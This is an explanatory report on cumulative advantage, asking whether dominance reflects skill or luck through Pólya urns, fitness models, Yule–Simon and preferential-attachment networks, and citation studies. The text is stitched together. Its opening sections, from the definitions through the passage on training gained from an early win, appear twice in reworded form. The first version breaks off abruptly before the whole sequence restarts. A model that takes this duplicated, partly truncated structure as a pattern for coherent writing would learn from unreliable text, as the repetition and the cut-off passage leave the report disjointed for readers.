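# Cumulative advantage: does dominance reflect skill or luck?

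## What cumulative advantage, skill, luck and dominance mean

Cumulative advantage is a process in which a competitor gains more because of what it already has, such as money, customers, citations or web links. The sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote about the pattern in 1968, after observing that prestigious scientists and institutions drew a disproportionate share of attention and resources. He named it the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew which says that those who have will be given more. Researchers in sociology, education, economics, biology and network science have since studied versions of it. Much of their work concerns whether success shows that the winner was better or that an early chance advantage grew.

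The simplest model is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The mathematician George Pólya introduced the model partly to describe the spread of infectious disease (Pemantle, 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*). If the urn represents a contest, the colours are competitors, the balls are their holdings, and each draw gives one competitor one unit of gain.

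The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then has two red balls and one black, so the chance of drawing red again is 2/3, and after a second red it is 3/4. Three reds in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice what a fair coin would give. Two reds and a black can come in three orders, each with probability 1/12 (for red, red, black, 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4), for a total of 1/4. By symmetry, the same holds with the colours swapped, so after three draws the urn is equally likely to contain one, two, three or four red balls out of five.

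Every possible count of reds remains equally likely after any number of draws. A particular sequence of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!, whatever the order, and there are n!/(k!(n−k)!) such sequences. As *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) shows, the product is 1/(n+1), which does not depend on k. With a fair coin, the counts would instead cluster around half.

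Over a long run, red's share of the urn settles at a value that varies from run to run. Pemantle gives the theorem that the share converges to a random limit, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when the urn starts with one ball of each colour. One colour or the other therefore ends up with more than 90% of the balls in a fifth of all runs, though neither is better than the other.

The early draws mostly decide the final share, because the urn then holds few balls. The first draw moves red's share from 50% to 67% or 33%. With fifty balls of each colour in the urn, a draw moves it by about half a percentage point. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* plots five simulated runs of 1,000 draws, and in these the final share is fairly clear after about a hundred draws. Early leads also often last. *The equalization probability of the Pólya urn* (2011) gives an exact formula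 for the chance that the trailing colour ever catches up. That chance is 1/2 after the first draw, when the lead is two balls to one, and 1/4 at three to one.

Starting with ten balls of each colour makes the final share much less variable. It follows a beta distribution (a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, whose two parameters here are the starting numbers of balls), with mean 0.5 and standard deviation about 0.11. A colour that falls behind on the first draw has an 82% chance of catching up at some point, and one colour or the other ends above 90% in only about eight runs in a million. The distribution depends on the size of each gain relative to the starting holdings, not on the number of balls as such. *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) states that if each draw adds Δ balls instead of one, the parameters become the starting numbers divided by Δ. Starting with ten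 balls of each colour and adding ten per draw therefore gives the same distribution of final shares as starting with one of each and adding one.

Among equal competitors, the feedback in this urn preserves a lead in share but does not, on average, widen it. With two red balls and one black, red's share after the next draw is 3/4 with probability 2/3 and 2/4 with probability 1/3, which averages to 2/3, its current share.

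### Fitness and the re-run test

Neither colour in the urn has any skill. In *Duration and Intensity of Cumulative Advantage Competitions*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2014) add skill by giving each competitor a positive number called its fitness. If the better competitor holds X and its rival holds Y, the better one gains the next unit with probability rX/(rX + Y), where r is its fitness divided by the rival's. When both hold the same amount, the better competitor is therefore r times as likely as its rival to gain the next unit. A ratio of 1.05 is a 5% edge, which will be the standard example of a modest one. With equal holdings, it gives the better competitor a 51.2% chance of gaining the next unit. If the better competitor holds 20 and its rival holds 21, the difference in holdings exactly cancels the edge, and each has a 50% chance.

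Luck is whatever makes the outcome differ when the same contest is rerun from the same start with the same abilities. For most of history such a rerun is only a thought experiment, but researchers have created parallel versions of song markets and similar settings. In the urn that starts with one ball of each color, all of the variation in final shares is luck by this definition.

Because the re-run test repeats the process from the same start, it detects luck along the way but not luck in the starting endowment. Monopoly illustrates both kinds. In the ordinary game, everyone begins with the same money, and the inequality comes from play and dice. In a variant by the sociologist Leonard Beeghly, which Rigney retells in *What Is the Matthew Effect?*, players begin with different sums, say $5,000, $1,000 and $500. If identical twins play that version, the richer twin almost always wins. The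 result is stable across re-runs, even though neither twin is better at Monopoly.

A stable result is therefore evidence of skill only if the players started out equal. If they did not, we can swap their endowments and see whether the same player keeps winning or whoever now has more money wins.

How much each kind of luck matters again depends on the size of the holdings. A colour that starts with three balls to the other's one ends ahead in seven runs out of eight. If it starts with thirty to ten, the same proportion, it ends ahead in all but about one run in 1,900. With these larger holdings, which colour ends ahead depends almost entirely on the endowment rather than the draws.

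### Three things that resemble cumulative advantage

Researchers use "cumulative advantage" and "Matthew effect" loosely. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2023), in *Inferring Cumulative Advantage from Longitudinal Records*, say they know of no precise mathematical definition of cumulative advantage for a general setting. Bask and Bask (2015), in *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis*, use "cumulative advantage" only for what happens within one person's life and "Matthew effect" for inequality between people. Rigney uses "Matthew effect" for any initial advantage that leads to more. It is more useful to limit the term to the extra recognition or resources that already recognised people receive for work of equal merit. The Matthew effect is then one case of cumulative advantage, which is the general process.

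In all of these cases, a process is one of cumulative advantage if giving a competitor extra holdings that it did nothing to earn raises its chance or rate of further gains. Three common patterns fail this causal test, even though their results can look similar.

The simplest alternative to cumulative advantage is a constant edge applied repeatedly. In the version Jiang and colleagues use as their comparison, the better competitor wins each unit with probability r/(r + 1), where r is its strength relative to its rival's, regardless of how many units each side holds. If a competitor with a 5% edge (r = 1.05) holds 10 units to its rival's 30, its chance of winning the next unit is still 51.2% under a constant edge, but 10.5/40.5, or about 26%, under cumulative advantage. An early setback therefore lowers its chance in every later draw under cumulative advantage, whereas under a constant edge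 later draws soon dilute the setback.

In some contests, reward rises much faster than ability. If a market pays in proportion to the twentieth power of ability, someone 5% more able than a rival earns about 2.65 times as much, because 1.05^20 ≈ 2.65. This inequality arises in a single round with no history, and extra holdings would not change either person's reward.

The last is mere persistence of rank, where people who did well early also do well later. Gelastopoulos and colleagues give a two-period example. Someone's first work has quality T + X₁ and their second has quality T + X₂, where T is fixed talent, X₁ and X₂ are independent luck, and all three have the same spread. The two results then have a correlation of one half, so someone whose first work was two points above average can expect the second to be one point above. The first result is evidence of T but does not affect the second.

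Fourie (2026), in *Testing for path dependence in economic history publications*, applies this distinction to real data. Among 1,262 articles in four economic history journals, those with 10% more citations at age two had nearly 8% more by ages five to eight. He treats this as establishing persistence, which is a statistical property. Path dependence is a claim about mechanism, namely that later outcomes depend on earlier outcomes and not only on fixed traits. The same figure would appear if better articles drew more citations both early and late.

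### Inequality, unpredictability and dominance

Inequality is a difference between competitors' outcomes within one run. Unpredictability is variation in one competitor's outcome across parallel runs. People tend to infer one from the other, but neither inference is sound.

Rigney's example of compound interest produces inequality that is entirely predictable. One account opens with $1,000 and another with $100, both at 10% a year. After ten years they stand at $2,594 and $259. The gap has grown from $900 to $2,335, but the ratio is still ten to one. This is cumulative advantage by the causal test, since a bigger balance earns more interest, yet every re-run would give the same result. The example also shows why it is useful to track shares as well as gaps, since the gap widens every year while the richer saver's share of the total stays the same.

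The table compares the examples. The third column measures inequality by the leader's average share in the long run, and the fourth measures unpredictability by the standard deviation of one side's share across re-runs.

| Contest between two sides | Do holdings cause gains? | Leader's average share | Spread across re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin for each unit | No | 50% | 0 |
| Constant 5% edge | No | 51% | 0 |
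| Reward as twentieth power of ability, 5% edge | No | 73% | 0 |
| Two accounts at equal interest, ten to one at the start | Yes | 91% | 0 |
| Pólya urn, ten balls each | Yes | 59% | 0.11 |
| Pólya urn, one ball each | Yes | 75% | 0.29 |

The third and last rows have nearly the same average inequality, 73% and 75%. Ability accounts for all of it in one contest and none of it in the other. An observer who saw only a single final share could not tell which contest had produced it.

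Dominance is a lead in share that is both large and lasting. There is no natural threshold for "large", but 90% is a convenient one. After three tosses of a fair coin, heads may lead tails by three to nothing, the largest possible lead in share, but the lead isn't lasting because the share drifts back towards half with more tosses. If an urn settles at 51% red, red's lead is lasting but too small to count as dominance. A lead of 90 balls to 10 in the urn meets both conditions, since the trailing colour's chance of ever drawing level is below one in 10¹⁷. The definition doesn't include fitness, so whether the dominant side is the better one remains an open question in each case.

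According to Pemantle, economists who rediscovered that the urn settles on a random share called this "lock-in". The term fits better if limited to a state in which the process itself can no longer displace the leader, whether or not the leader is better. The Pólya urn never reaches such a state, since the trailing colour always has some chance of overtaking, even if tiny.

### A competitor that an early win made better

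So far we have treated ability as fixed. Often it changes, which makes the definitions somewhat harder to apply. Suppose two competitors start out equal, and the winner of the first unit uses it for training that gives a lasting 5% edge. Is that competitor's later success due to skill?

When the winner of the first unit buys training, the resulting edge can count as skill or luck, depending on the starting point. Measured after the training, it is skill, because fitness means only the probability of taking the next unit at equal holdings, and the trained competitor's probability is 51.2%. If the competition is re-run from the original start, the other competitor wins the first unit and buys the training in half of the re-runs, so which of them ends up skilled is luck. If the re-runs start the day after the training, the same side has the edge every time, so it counts as skill again and the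 early win is part of that side's endowment.

I don't think these answers conflict.

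## What cumulative advantage, skill, luck and dominance mean

Cumulative advantage is a process in which what a competitor already has, such as money, customers, citations or web links, causes it to gain more. In 1968, the sociologist Robert K. Merton described how prestigious scientists and institutions drew a disproportionate share of attention and resources. He named this pattern the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more. Researchers in sociology, education, economics, biology and network science have since studied forms of it. Much of their work concerns whether success shows that the winner was better, since an early accident may have grown into a large lead.

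The simplest model of cumulative advantage is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. The mathematician George Pólya introduced the model partly to describe the spread of infectious disease (Pemantle 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*). If the urn represents a contest, the colours are competitors, the balls are their holdings, and each draw gives one competitor one unit of gain.

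The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then has two red balls and one black, so the chance of drawing red again is 2/3, and after a second red it is 3/4. Three reds in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice the chance of three heads from a fair coin. Two reds and a black can come in three orders. Red, red, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and so does each of the other two orders, for a total of 1/4. By symmetry, the same probabilities hold with the colours swapped, so after three draws the urn is equally likely to contain one, two, three or four red balls out of five.

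Every possible count of reds remains equally likely after any number of draws. A particular sequence of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!, whatever order the reds come in, and there are n!/(k!(n−k)!) such sequences. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) shows that the product is 1/(n+1), which does not depend on k. With a fair coin, the counts would cluster around half the draws.

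In a long run, red's share settles at some value, and a new run from the same start settles at a different one. Pemantle gives the theorem that the share converges to a random limit, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when the urn starts with one ball of each colour. One colour or the other therefore ends above 90% in a fifth of all runs, though neither is better.

The early draws largely determine the final share, because the urn then holds few balls. The first draw moves red's share from 50% to 67% or 33%. With fifty balls of each colour in the urn, a draw moves it by about half a percentage point. In the five simulated runs of 1,000 draws plotted in *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods*, the final share is fairly clear after about a hundred draws. Early leads also often last. *The equalization probability of the Pólya urn* (2011) gives an exact formula for the chance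 that the trailing colour ever draws level, which is 1/2 after one draw, at two balls to one, and 1/4 at three to one.

If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the final share varies much less. It follows a beta distribution (a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, whose two parameters here are the starting numbers of balls), with mean 0.5 and standard deviation about 0.11. A colour that falls behind on the first draw has an 82% chance of drawing level at some point, and one colour ends above 90% in only about eight runs in a million. The spread depends on the size of each gain relative to the starting holdings, not on the number of balls as such. *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) states that if each draw adds Δ balls instead of one, the parameters become the starting numbers divided by Δ. Starting with ten balls of each colour and adding ten per draw is therefore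 equivalent to starting with one of each and adding one.

When the urn holds two red balls and one black, red's share after the next draw is 3/4 with probability 2/3 and 2/4 with probability 1/3. The average is 2/3, the same as red's current share. Among equal competitors, the feedback in this urn therefore preserves a lead in share, on average, without widening it.

### Fitness and the re-run test

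Neither colour in the urn has any skill. *Duration and Intensity of Cumulative Advantage Competitions* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2014) adds skill by giving each competitor a positive number, its fitness. If the better competitor holds X and its rival holds Y, the better one gains the next unit with probability rX/(rX + Y), where r is its fitness divided by the rival's. When both hold the same amount, the better competitor is therefore r times as likely as its rival to gain the next unit. This report uses a ratio of 1.05, a 5% edge, as its standard example of a modest edge. With equal holdings, it gives the better competitor a 51.2% chance of the next unit. If the better competitor holds 20 units and its rival holds 21, the chance is 50%, because the deficit in holdings exactly cancels the edge.

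Luck is whatever makes the outcome differ when the same contest is rerun from the same start with the same abilities. Most historical contests can only be rerun as a thought experiment, but researchers have run parallel versions of song markets and similar settings. In the urn that starts with one ball of each color, all of the variation in final shares is luck by this test.

Because the re-run test repeats the process from the same start, it detects luck along the way but not luck in the starting endowment. In ordinary Monopoly, everyone begins with the same money, and the inequality comes from play and dice. In a variant by the sociologist Leonard Beeghly, which Rigney retells in *What Is the Matthew Effect?*, players begin with different sums, say $5,000, $1,000 and $500. If identical twins played that version, the richer twin would almost always win. The same twin would almost always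 win a re-run too, so the result is stable even though neither twin is better at Monopoly.

A stable result is therefore evidence of skill only if the players started with equal endowments. If they didn't, we can swap their endowments and see whether the same player keeps winning or whoever has more money wins.

How much each kind of luck matters again depends on the size of the holdings. If one colour starts with three balls and the other with one, the colour with more balls ends ahead in seven runs out of eight. If they start with thirty and ten, the same proportion, it ends ahead in all but about one run in 1,900, so the endowment almost entirely determines which colour leads.

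### What resembles cumulative advantage

Researchers use the terms "cumulative advantage" and "Matthew effect" loosely. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2023) write in *Inferring Cumulative Advantage from Longitudinal Records* that they know of no precise mathematical definition of cumulative advantage for a general setting. In *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis*, Bask and Bask (2015) use "cumulative advantage" for what happens within one person's life and "Matthew effect" for inequality between people. Rigney uses "Matthew effect" for any initial advantage that leads to further advantage. A more useful definition limits the Matthew effect to the extra recognition or resources that already recognised people receive for work of equal merit, which makes it one case of the general process of cumulative advantage.

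Cumulative advantage is a causal claim, so a thought experiment can test for it. If giving a competitor extra holdings that it did nothing to earn would raise its chance or rate of further gains, the process is one of cumulative advantage. Several common patterns fail this test even though they can produce similar results.

The simplest alternative is a constant edge applied repeatedly, which Jiang and colleagues use as their comparison. Each unit goes to the better competitor with probability r/(r + 1), regardless of how many units each side already holds. Suppose a competitor with a 5% edge (r = 1.05) holds 10 units and its rival holds 30. Its chance of winning the next unit is still 51.2% under a constant edge, but 10.5/40.5, or about 26%, under cumulative advantage. An early setback therefore affects every later draw under cumulative advantage, while its effect soon fades under a constant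 edge.

In other contests, reward rises much faster than ability. If a market pays in proportion to the twentieth power of ability, a competitor with 5% more ability than a rival earns about 2.65 times as much (1.05^20). This large inequality arises in a single round, with no history, and extra holdings would not change it.

Mere persistence of rank, where the people who did well early also do well later, is the hardest pattern to tell apart from cumulative advantage. Gelastopoulos and colleagues give a two-period example. Someone's first work has quality T + X₁ and their second has quality T + X₂, where T is fixed talent and X₁ and X₂ are independent luck, all with the same spread. The two results have a correlation of one half. Someone whose first work is two points above average can therefore expect their second to be one point above average, because the first result is evidence of their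 talent, even though it has no effect on the second.

Fourie (2026), in *Testing for path dependence in economic history publications*, applies this distinction to real data. Among 1,262 articles in four economic history journals, he finds that those with 10% more citations at age two have nearly 8% more by ages five to eight. He treats this as establishing persistence, a statistical property. Path dependence is a claim about mechanism, that later outcomes depend on earlier ones and not only on fixed traits. The same figure would appear if better articles drew more citations both early and late.

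### Inequality, unpredictability and dominance

Inequality is a difference between competitors' outcomes within one run. Unpredictability is variation in one competitor's outcome across parallel runs. Either can exist without the other, so we can't infer one from the other.

In Rigney's example of compound interest, inequality is entirely predictable. One account opens with $1,000 and another with $100, and both earn 10% a year. After ten years they hold $2,594 and $259. The gap has widened every year, from $900 to $2,335, but the ratio is still ten to one, so the richer saver's share of the total hasn't changed. This is why shares are worth tracking as well as gaps. The example meets the causal test for cumulative advantage, because a bigger balance earns more interest, but every re-run would give the same result.

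The table compares the examples by inequality, measured as the leader's average share in the long run, and unpredictability, measured as the standard deviation of one side's share across re-runs.

| Contest between two sides | Do holdings cause gains? | Leader's average share | Spread across re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin for each unit | No | 50% | 0 |
| Constant 5% edge | No | 51% | 0 |
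| Reward as twentieth power of ability, 5% edge | No | 73% | 0 |
| Two accounts at equal interest, ten to one at the start | Yes | 91% | 0 |
| Pólya urn, ten balls each | Yes | 59% | 0.11 |
| Pólya urn, one ball each | Yes | 75% | 0.29 |

Average inequality is nearly the same in the twentieth-power market (73%) and the urn with one ball each (75%). Ability explains all of the inequality in the market and none of it in the urn, but an observer who saw only a single final share could not tell which contest had produced it.

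Dominance is a lead in share that is both large and lasting. There is no natural threshold for "large", but 90% is convenient. After three tosses of a fair coin, heads may lead tails by three to nothing, the largest possible lead in share, but the share then drifts back towards half. An urn that settles at 51% red has a lasting leader, but the lead is too small to count as dominance. A lead of 90 balls to 10 in an urn is large, and it counts as lasting because the trailing colour's chance of ever drawing level is below one in 10¹⁷. The definition does not include fitness, so the dominant side may or may not be the better one.

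According to Pemantle, economists rediscovered that the urn settles on a random mix of colours and called this "lock-in". The term is better reserved for a state in which the process can no longer displace the leader, whether or not the leader is the better option. The Pólya urn never reaches such a state, because the trailing colour always has some chance of overtaking, however small.

### When an early win makes a competitor better

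So far ability has stayed fixed. In practice it often changes, which makes the definitions somewhat harder to apply. Suppose two competitors start out equal, and the first win also pays for training that gives the winner a lasting 5% edge. It is then unclear whether the winner's later success is due to skill.

Whether an edge gained from training counts as skill or luck depends on when the comparison starts. Suppose the competitor that wins first gets the training. It is then more skilled, because with equal holdings it takes the next unit with probability 51.2%, which is all that fitness means. But if the competition is re-run from the original start, the other competitor wins first and gets the training in half of the re-runs, so luck determines which one ends up skilled. If the re-runs start the day after the training instead, the same side has the edge every time, so the edge counts as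 skill and the early win is part of the endowment.

These answers are compatible because they address different questions. An employer choosing between the two competitors today has reason to care about their present fitness, whatever its source. Someone who wants to know whether the outcome was foreseeable at the start needs the re-run from the beginning.

Whether the two sides differ in fitness also depends on what counts as a holding. If training counts, then giving both sides equal holdings means training both, and the difference in fitness disappears. A workable rule is to count anything that could in principle change hands, such as money or customers, as a holding and anything that could not as fitness. Training then counts as fitness, but the early win still matters mostly through holdings at first. At two units to one, the trained leader's chance of the next gain is 67.7%, compared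 with 66.7% without the training.

Cumulative advantage is harder to separate from skill in real cases. In *Cumulative Advantage in the Skill Development of STEM Graduate Students*, Feldon, Maher and colleagues (2016) studied 75 students in science, technology and engineering, comparing those who were initially stronger with those who were initially weaker. Each student wrote a research proposal in the autumn and revised it in the spring. The initially stronger students gained more skill over the year, even after the researchers controlled for autumn scores, and more often reported that their advisers demanded independence. These findings are consistent with the idea that a head start leads to better training. But the head starts were not assigned at random, and a student who learns fast would both begin ahead and gain more.

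### The question in exact form

Assume again that abilities are fixed. In the model that Jiang and colleagues analyse, the more skilled competitor eventually prevails, with or without cumulative advantage. As they point out, this is of little practical use without knowing how long it takes. Let the better competitor start with x units and its rival with y, with fitness ratio r. The problem is to find how likely the better competitor is to lead after t further units of gain, what share it then holds, and how large t must be before its lead is likely to last.

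## Yule–Simon and preferential attachment: great inequality among equals

The Pólya urn has the same two competitors forever. In most real contests, new competitors keep entering, as when researchers publish new papers or people found new towns. If existing competitors also gain in proportion to their size, a few grow very large and most stay tiny, even when all are equally good. For large k, the sizes follow a power law, with the share of competitors of size k roughly proportional to k raised to a fixed negative power. A power law has a heavy tail, meaning very large sizes are far more common than under a bell curve or an exponential distribution.

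### From species to web pages

In 1925 the statistician Udny Yule proposed a model to explain why most genera contain few species and a few contain very many. Dodds (2025), in *Mechanisms for Generating Power-Law Size Distributions, Part 3*, lists it as the first theoretical mechanism for the pattern. In the model, every species has the same chance of giving rise to another in its genus, so a genus with ten species grows ten times as fast as a genus with one. New genera also keep appearing.

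Suppose the number of genera doubles every million years, and so does the number of species in a typical genus. An eighth of all genera are then at least three million years old, and a genus of that age has about eight species. So about an eighth of genera have eight species or more, and by the same reasoning a sixteenth have sixteen or more. The size of a genus grows exponentially with its age, while the share of genera that have reached a given age falls exponentially with that age, so genus sizes follow a power law.

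Simon (1955), in *On a class of skew distribution functions*, generalized the idea. He saw similar distributions in word frequencies, papers per scientist, city populations, incomes and species per genus. These subjects have little else in common, so he conjectured that they share only a probability mechanism.

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science, brought the idea to networks. According to *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (Newman, 2008), Price showed in 1965 that citation counts follow a power law, and in 1976 proposed a model he called cumulative advantage. In the model, each new paper cites m earlier ones on average, and the chance of citing a given paper is proportional to its existing citations plus a constant r. Without the constant, a new paper could never receive its first citation. The model produces a power law with exponent 2 + r/m,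 and Price took r = 1.

In 1999 Barabási and Albert independently proposed a similar process, now called preferential attachment, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*. Web links were a leading example, but they applied the process to networks in general, including power grids and film actors who appear together. They also tested which parts of the process are necessary for the power law.

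### Simon's result, step by step

Simon's model starts with one competitor of size 1 and adds one unit of size at each step. With probability α, the unit becomes a new competitor. Otherwise it goes to an existing competitor, chosen with probability proportional to size. In a text, each unit is a word, and the writer either uses a new word or repeats one picked at random from the text so far.

Let N_k be the number of competitors of size k when the total is t. A particular competitor of size k gains the next unit with probability (1 − α)k/t. The number at size k rises when a competitor of size k − 1 gains, and falls when a competitor of size k gains. For k of 2 or more, the expected change in one step is therefore

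(1 − α)[(k − 1)N_(k−1) − kN_k]/t.

At size 1 the inflow comes from newcomers instead, so the expected change is α − (1 − α)N_1/t.

After many steps there are about αt competitors. Suppose that the share of them at each size settles at a constant, p_k. Then N_k is αt·p_k, which grows by αp_k per step. Setting this equal to the expected change gives

p_1 = 1/(2 − α), and p_k = p_(k−1) × (k − 1)/(k + 1/(1 − α)).

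For large k, the multiplier in the second equation is close to 1 − b/k, where b = 1 + 1/(1 − α). The function k^(−b) shrinks by nearly the same factor between k − 1 and k, so the share of competitors of size k falls as k^(−b).

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 2.11 | 3 |
| Average size | 10 | 2 |
| Share still at size 1 | 53% | 67% |
| Share at size 100 or more | 1 in 159 | 1 in 5,050 |
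| Share at size 1,000 or more | 1 in 2,050 | 1 in 500,500 |
| Part of the total held by the largest 1% | 66% | 14% |

Large competitors are more common at α = 0.1 partly because the average competitor is larger. But units are also more concentrated, since newcomers take only a tenth of them and existing competitors share the rest in proportion to their size. The largest 1% of competitors then hold about two thirds of all units, although no competitor in the model is better than any other.

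### The square-root growth law

In the Barabási–Albert model, the competitors are the nodes of a network, and each node's size is its number of links. At each step one new node arrives and makes m links to existing nodes, choosing each with probability proportional to the number of links it already has. *Mean-field theory for scale-free random networks*, by Barabási, Albert and Jeong, derives how a single node grows as follows.

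After t steps there are about mt links. Each has two ends, so the nodes' link counts add up to 2mt. A node with k links therefore gains new ones at an average rate of m × k/(2mt) = k/(2t) per step. If it entered at time t_i with m links, the solution is

k = m(t/t_i)^(1/2).

A node's expected number of links grows in proportion to the square root of the ratio of the current time to the time the node joined. When the network quadruples in size, the expected number of links doubles for each node already in it.

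We can find the exponent by treating this average as if it were each node's actual size. A node then has at least k links if it entered by time m²t/k². Entry times are spread evenly, so a fraction m²/k² of nodes entered by then. Differentiating gives the density of nodes with k links, 2m²/k³, so the exponent is 3 for any m.

The exponent is correct, but Ruijgrok (2020), in *A critique of the Mean Field Approximation in preferential attachment networks*, objects that the argument reaches it partly by accident. The derivation ignores the considerable variation in size among nodes of the same age. It still works because the number of old nodes that end up with fewer than k links is about the same as the number of younger ones that end up with more. The formula fails for small k. With m = 1, it gives 2 as the share of nodes with one link, which is impossible.

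For m = 1, Krapivsky and Redner derive the exact share of nodes with k links in *Organization of Growing Random Networks*, using the same kind of accounting as for Simon's model. The share is 4/[k(k + 1)(k + 2)], which matches Simon's model at α = 0.5 because each new link joins a newcomer to an existing node chosen in proportion to its size, so half of all gains go to newcomers.

Barabási and Albert checked whether both growth and preference are necessary. When newcomers linked to all existing nodes with equal probability, large nodes became exponentially rare. If each newcomer adds one link, about one node in 210 has 20 links or more with preference, but only one in 524,000 without it. When they kept the preference but fixed the number of nodes, the distribution never settled, and eventually every node was linked to every other.

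### How much is early entry and how much is luck

In the growth law, a node's expected size depends only on when it entered, but its actual size also depends on chance. The table applies formulas from Krapivsky and Redner's *Statistics of Lead Changes in Popularity-Driven Systems* to a network of a million nodes in which each newcomer makes one link.

| Place in order of entry | Expected links | Range in the middle 90% of runs |
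|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,128 | 89 to 2,772 |
| 100th | 100 | 6 to 299 |
| 10,000th | 10 | 1 to 29 |
| 500,000th | 1.4 | 1 to 3 |

The average node has two links, while the first node to enter has an expected 1,128, or 564 times as many. In the luckiest 5% of runs, the first node ends with more than 2,772 links, about 2.5 times its expected number. In the unluckiest 5%, it ends with fewer than 89, which is below the expected number for the 100th node.

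If every re-run keeps the same order of entry, early entry is part of the endowment, even though it isn't skill, and only the spread around the expected size is luck.

The leader is almost always one of the earliest entrants, and chance largely decides which one. In Krapivsky and Redner's simulations, the node with the most links was among the first ten to enter in about 90% of runs, and outside the first thirty in less than 1%. The first node, which started with two links while the others started with one, kept the lead throughout in about 28% of runs.

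As in the Pólya urn, most of the leader's luck comes very early. Suppose the network starts with two nodes and a link between them. The third node is equally likely to link to either. If it chooses the first, that node's expected final size rises from 1,128 links to 1,504; if it chooses the second, the first node's expected final size falls to 752, half as many. By the time the network has 10,000 links, the first node has about 113 on average, and one more link raises its expected final size by less than 1%. If it has 113 links at that point, it will typically finish within about 9% of the size then expected.

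Luck matters more among nodes that are big but not at the very top. If size followed the growth law exactly, a node with 100 links in this network would have entered about 100th. But by Krapivsky and Redner's formula, the average place of entry for such nodes is about 1,120th, and a node that enters 1,120th gets only 30 links on average. Late entrants greatly outnumber early ones, so many of the nodes that reach 100 links entered relatively late and were lucky.

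In Simon's model, too, order of entry is a good guide to average rank but a poor guide to the rank of any one competitor. Dodds, Dewhurst and colleagues (2016) ran 1,000 simulations with α = 0.01 in *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage*. From about the tenth entrant on, the middle 95% of each competitor's final ranks covered a hundredfold range.

The first competitor in Simon's model has an extra advantage when newcomers are rare. At α = 0.1, the second competitor arrives on average ten steps after the start, and until then the first takes every unit. When the total reaches one million units, the formulas of Dodds and colleagues give the first competitor an expected size of about 261,000 and the second about 32,000. They find that the first exceeds the power law that fits the others by a factor of roughly 1/α. The Barabási–Albert model adds a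 new node at every step, so it doesn't have this anomaly if it starts from a very small network.

### Why an equal latecomer almost never catches up

When the 100th node arrives with one link, the first has about eleven on average. Both then grow by the same expected factor, like two savings accounts at equal interest, so their expected numbers of links stay at about eleven to one and the newcomer needs luck to catch up.

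The Pólya urn shows how much luck a newcomer needs to overtake the first node. Suppose the first node has eleven links and the newcomer has one. If we ignore links to other nodes, each new link goes to one of these two in proportion to the links they already hold, as in an urn with eleven balls of one colour and one of the other. When an urn starts with *a* balls of one colour and one of the other, the trailing colour has a 1/2^(*a*−1) chance of ever drawing level and half that chance of ending ahead. The newcomer therefore has a 1 in 1,024 chance of drawing level and a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending ahead.

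In some runs, bad luck leaves the first node with only two or three links by then instead of eleven, and most of the newcomer's chance of overtaking it comes from these runs. Across all runs, the 100th node ends ahead of the first about 6% of the time, and the 10,000th about 0.6%. To lead the whole network, a latecomer must also beat every other early entrant.

Many latecomers never get started. The chance that a node still has only its original link is the square root of the ratio of its entry time to the current time. When the network has quadrupled in size, half of the nodes that arrived at the starting point of that growth have gained nothing. Dodds and colleagues find that the expected wait for a newcomer's first gain in Simon's model is infinite, because a few extremely long waits dominate the average. If α is below 0.5, a newcomer that enters at size 2 instead of 1 has a finite expected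 wait. A latecomer no fitter than its rivals can therefore improve its prospects considerably by bringing some holdings from outside.

### The models against data

These models prove that great inequality can arise without unequal ability, but not that proportional growth among equals produced the inequality in any real case. A model that matches the observed exponent is only weak evidence for preferential attachment, because other processes also generate power laws and versions of preferential attachment can produce many different exponents. Barabási and Albert measured exponents from 2.1 for web links to about 4 for a power grid, whereas their basic model always gives 3. Small changes to the model remove this mismatch. In *Organization of Growing Random Networks*, Krapivsky and Redner show that changing only the attachment rate of one-link nodes can produce any exponent above 2.

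The advantage of early entry provides a stricter test of Price's model. Newman examined 2,407 papers on the theory of networks, published between 1998 and 2008. He estimated the model's two parameters from the overall distribution of citations, then used them, without adjusting them further, to predict average citations by order of publication. The prediction fitted well. The first tenth of the papers received 101 citations each on average, the second tenth 26, and the last tenth 0.08.

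Dodds and colleagues tested the predicted first-mover advantage on 692 papers with "scale-free networks" in the title. The decline in citations from earlier papers to later ones implied α of about 0.11. Barabási and Albert's paper, which started the topic, had 9.78 times as many citations as the trend implied, which gives α of about 0.10. The two estimates agree closely, but this is a single example, and the first estimate has an error of 0.09 either way.

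Other cases contradict the models. Newman found no first-mover advantage among papers on adult neural stem cells, probably because they belong to an older and larger literature. He also reports that Adamic and Huberman found none on the web. Dodds and colleagues acknowledge that Simon's model fits the exponents of many systems that have no dominant first member. They suggest that newcomers may have been more frequent early on, or that some other process built up the first competitors before proportional growth took over. Both explanations are plausible, but each adds an assumption that researchers cannot confirm from the size distribution alone.

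Even where the model fits the age pattern, equal ability remains an assumption. Newman points out that the first papers in a field may attract citations because they are better, or because their authors deserve credit for opening the subject. If early entrants tend to be more able, a model that leaves out ability can still match the averages.

Newman's data also include late papers that did far better than the model predicts. To find them, he compared each paper with others published around the same time, which removes the advantage of age. One paper from 2006 had only 63 citations but was 7.2 standard deviations above the average for its contemporaries, slightly more than the 7.1 for the most cited paper in the set, which had 2,623 citations.

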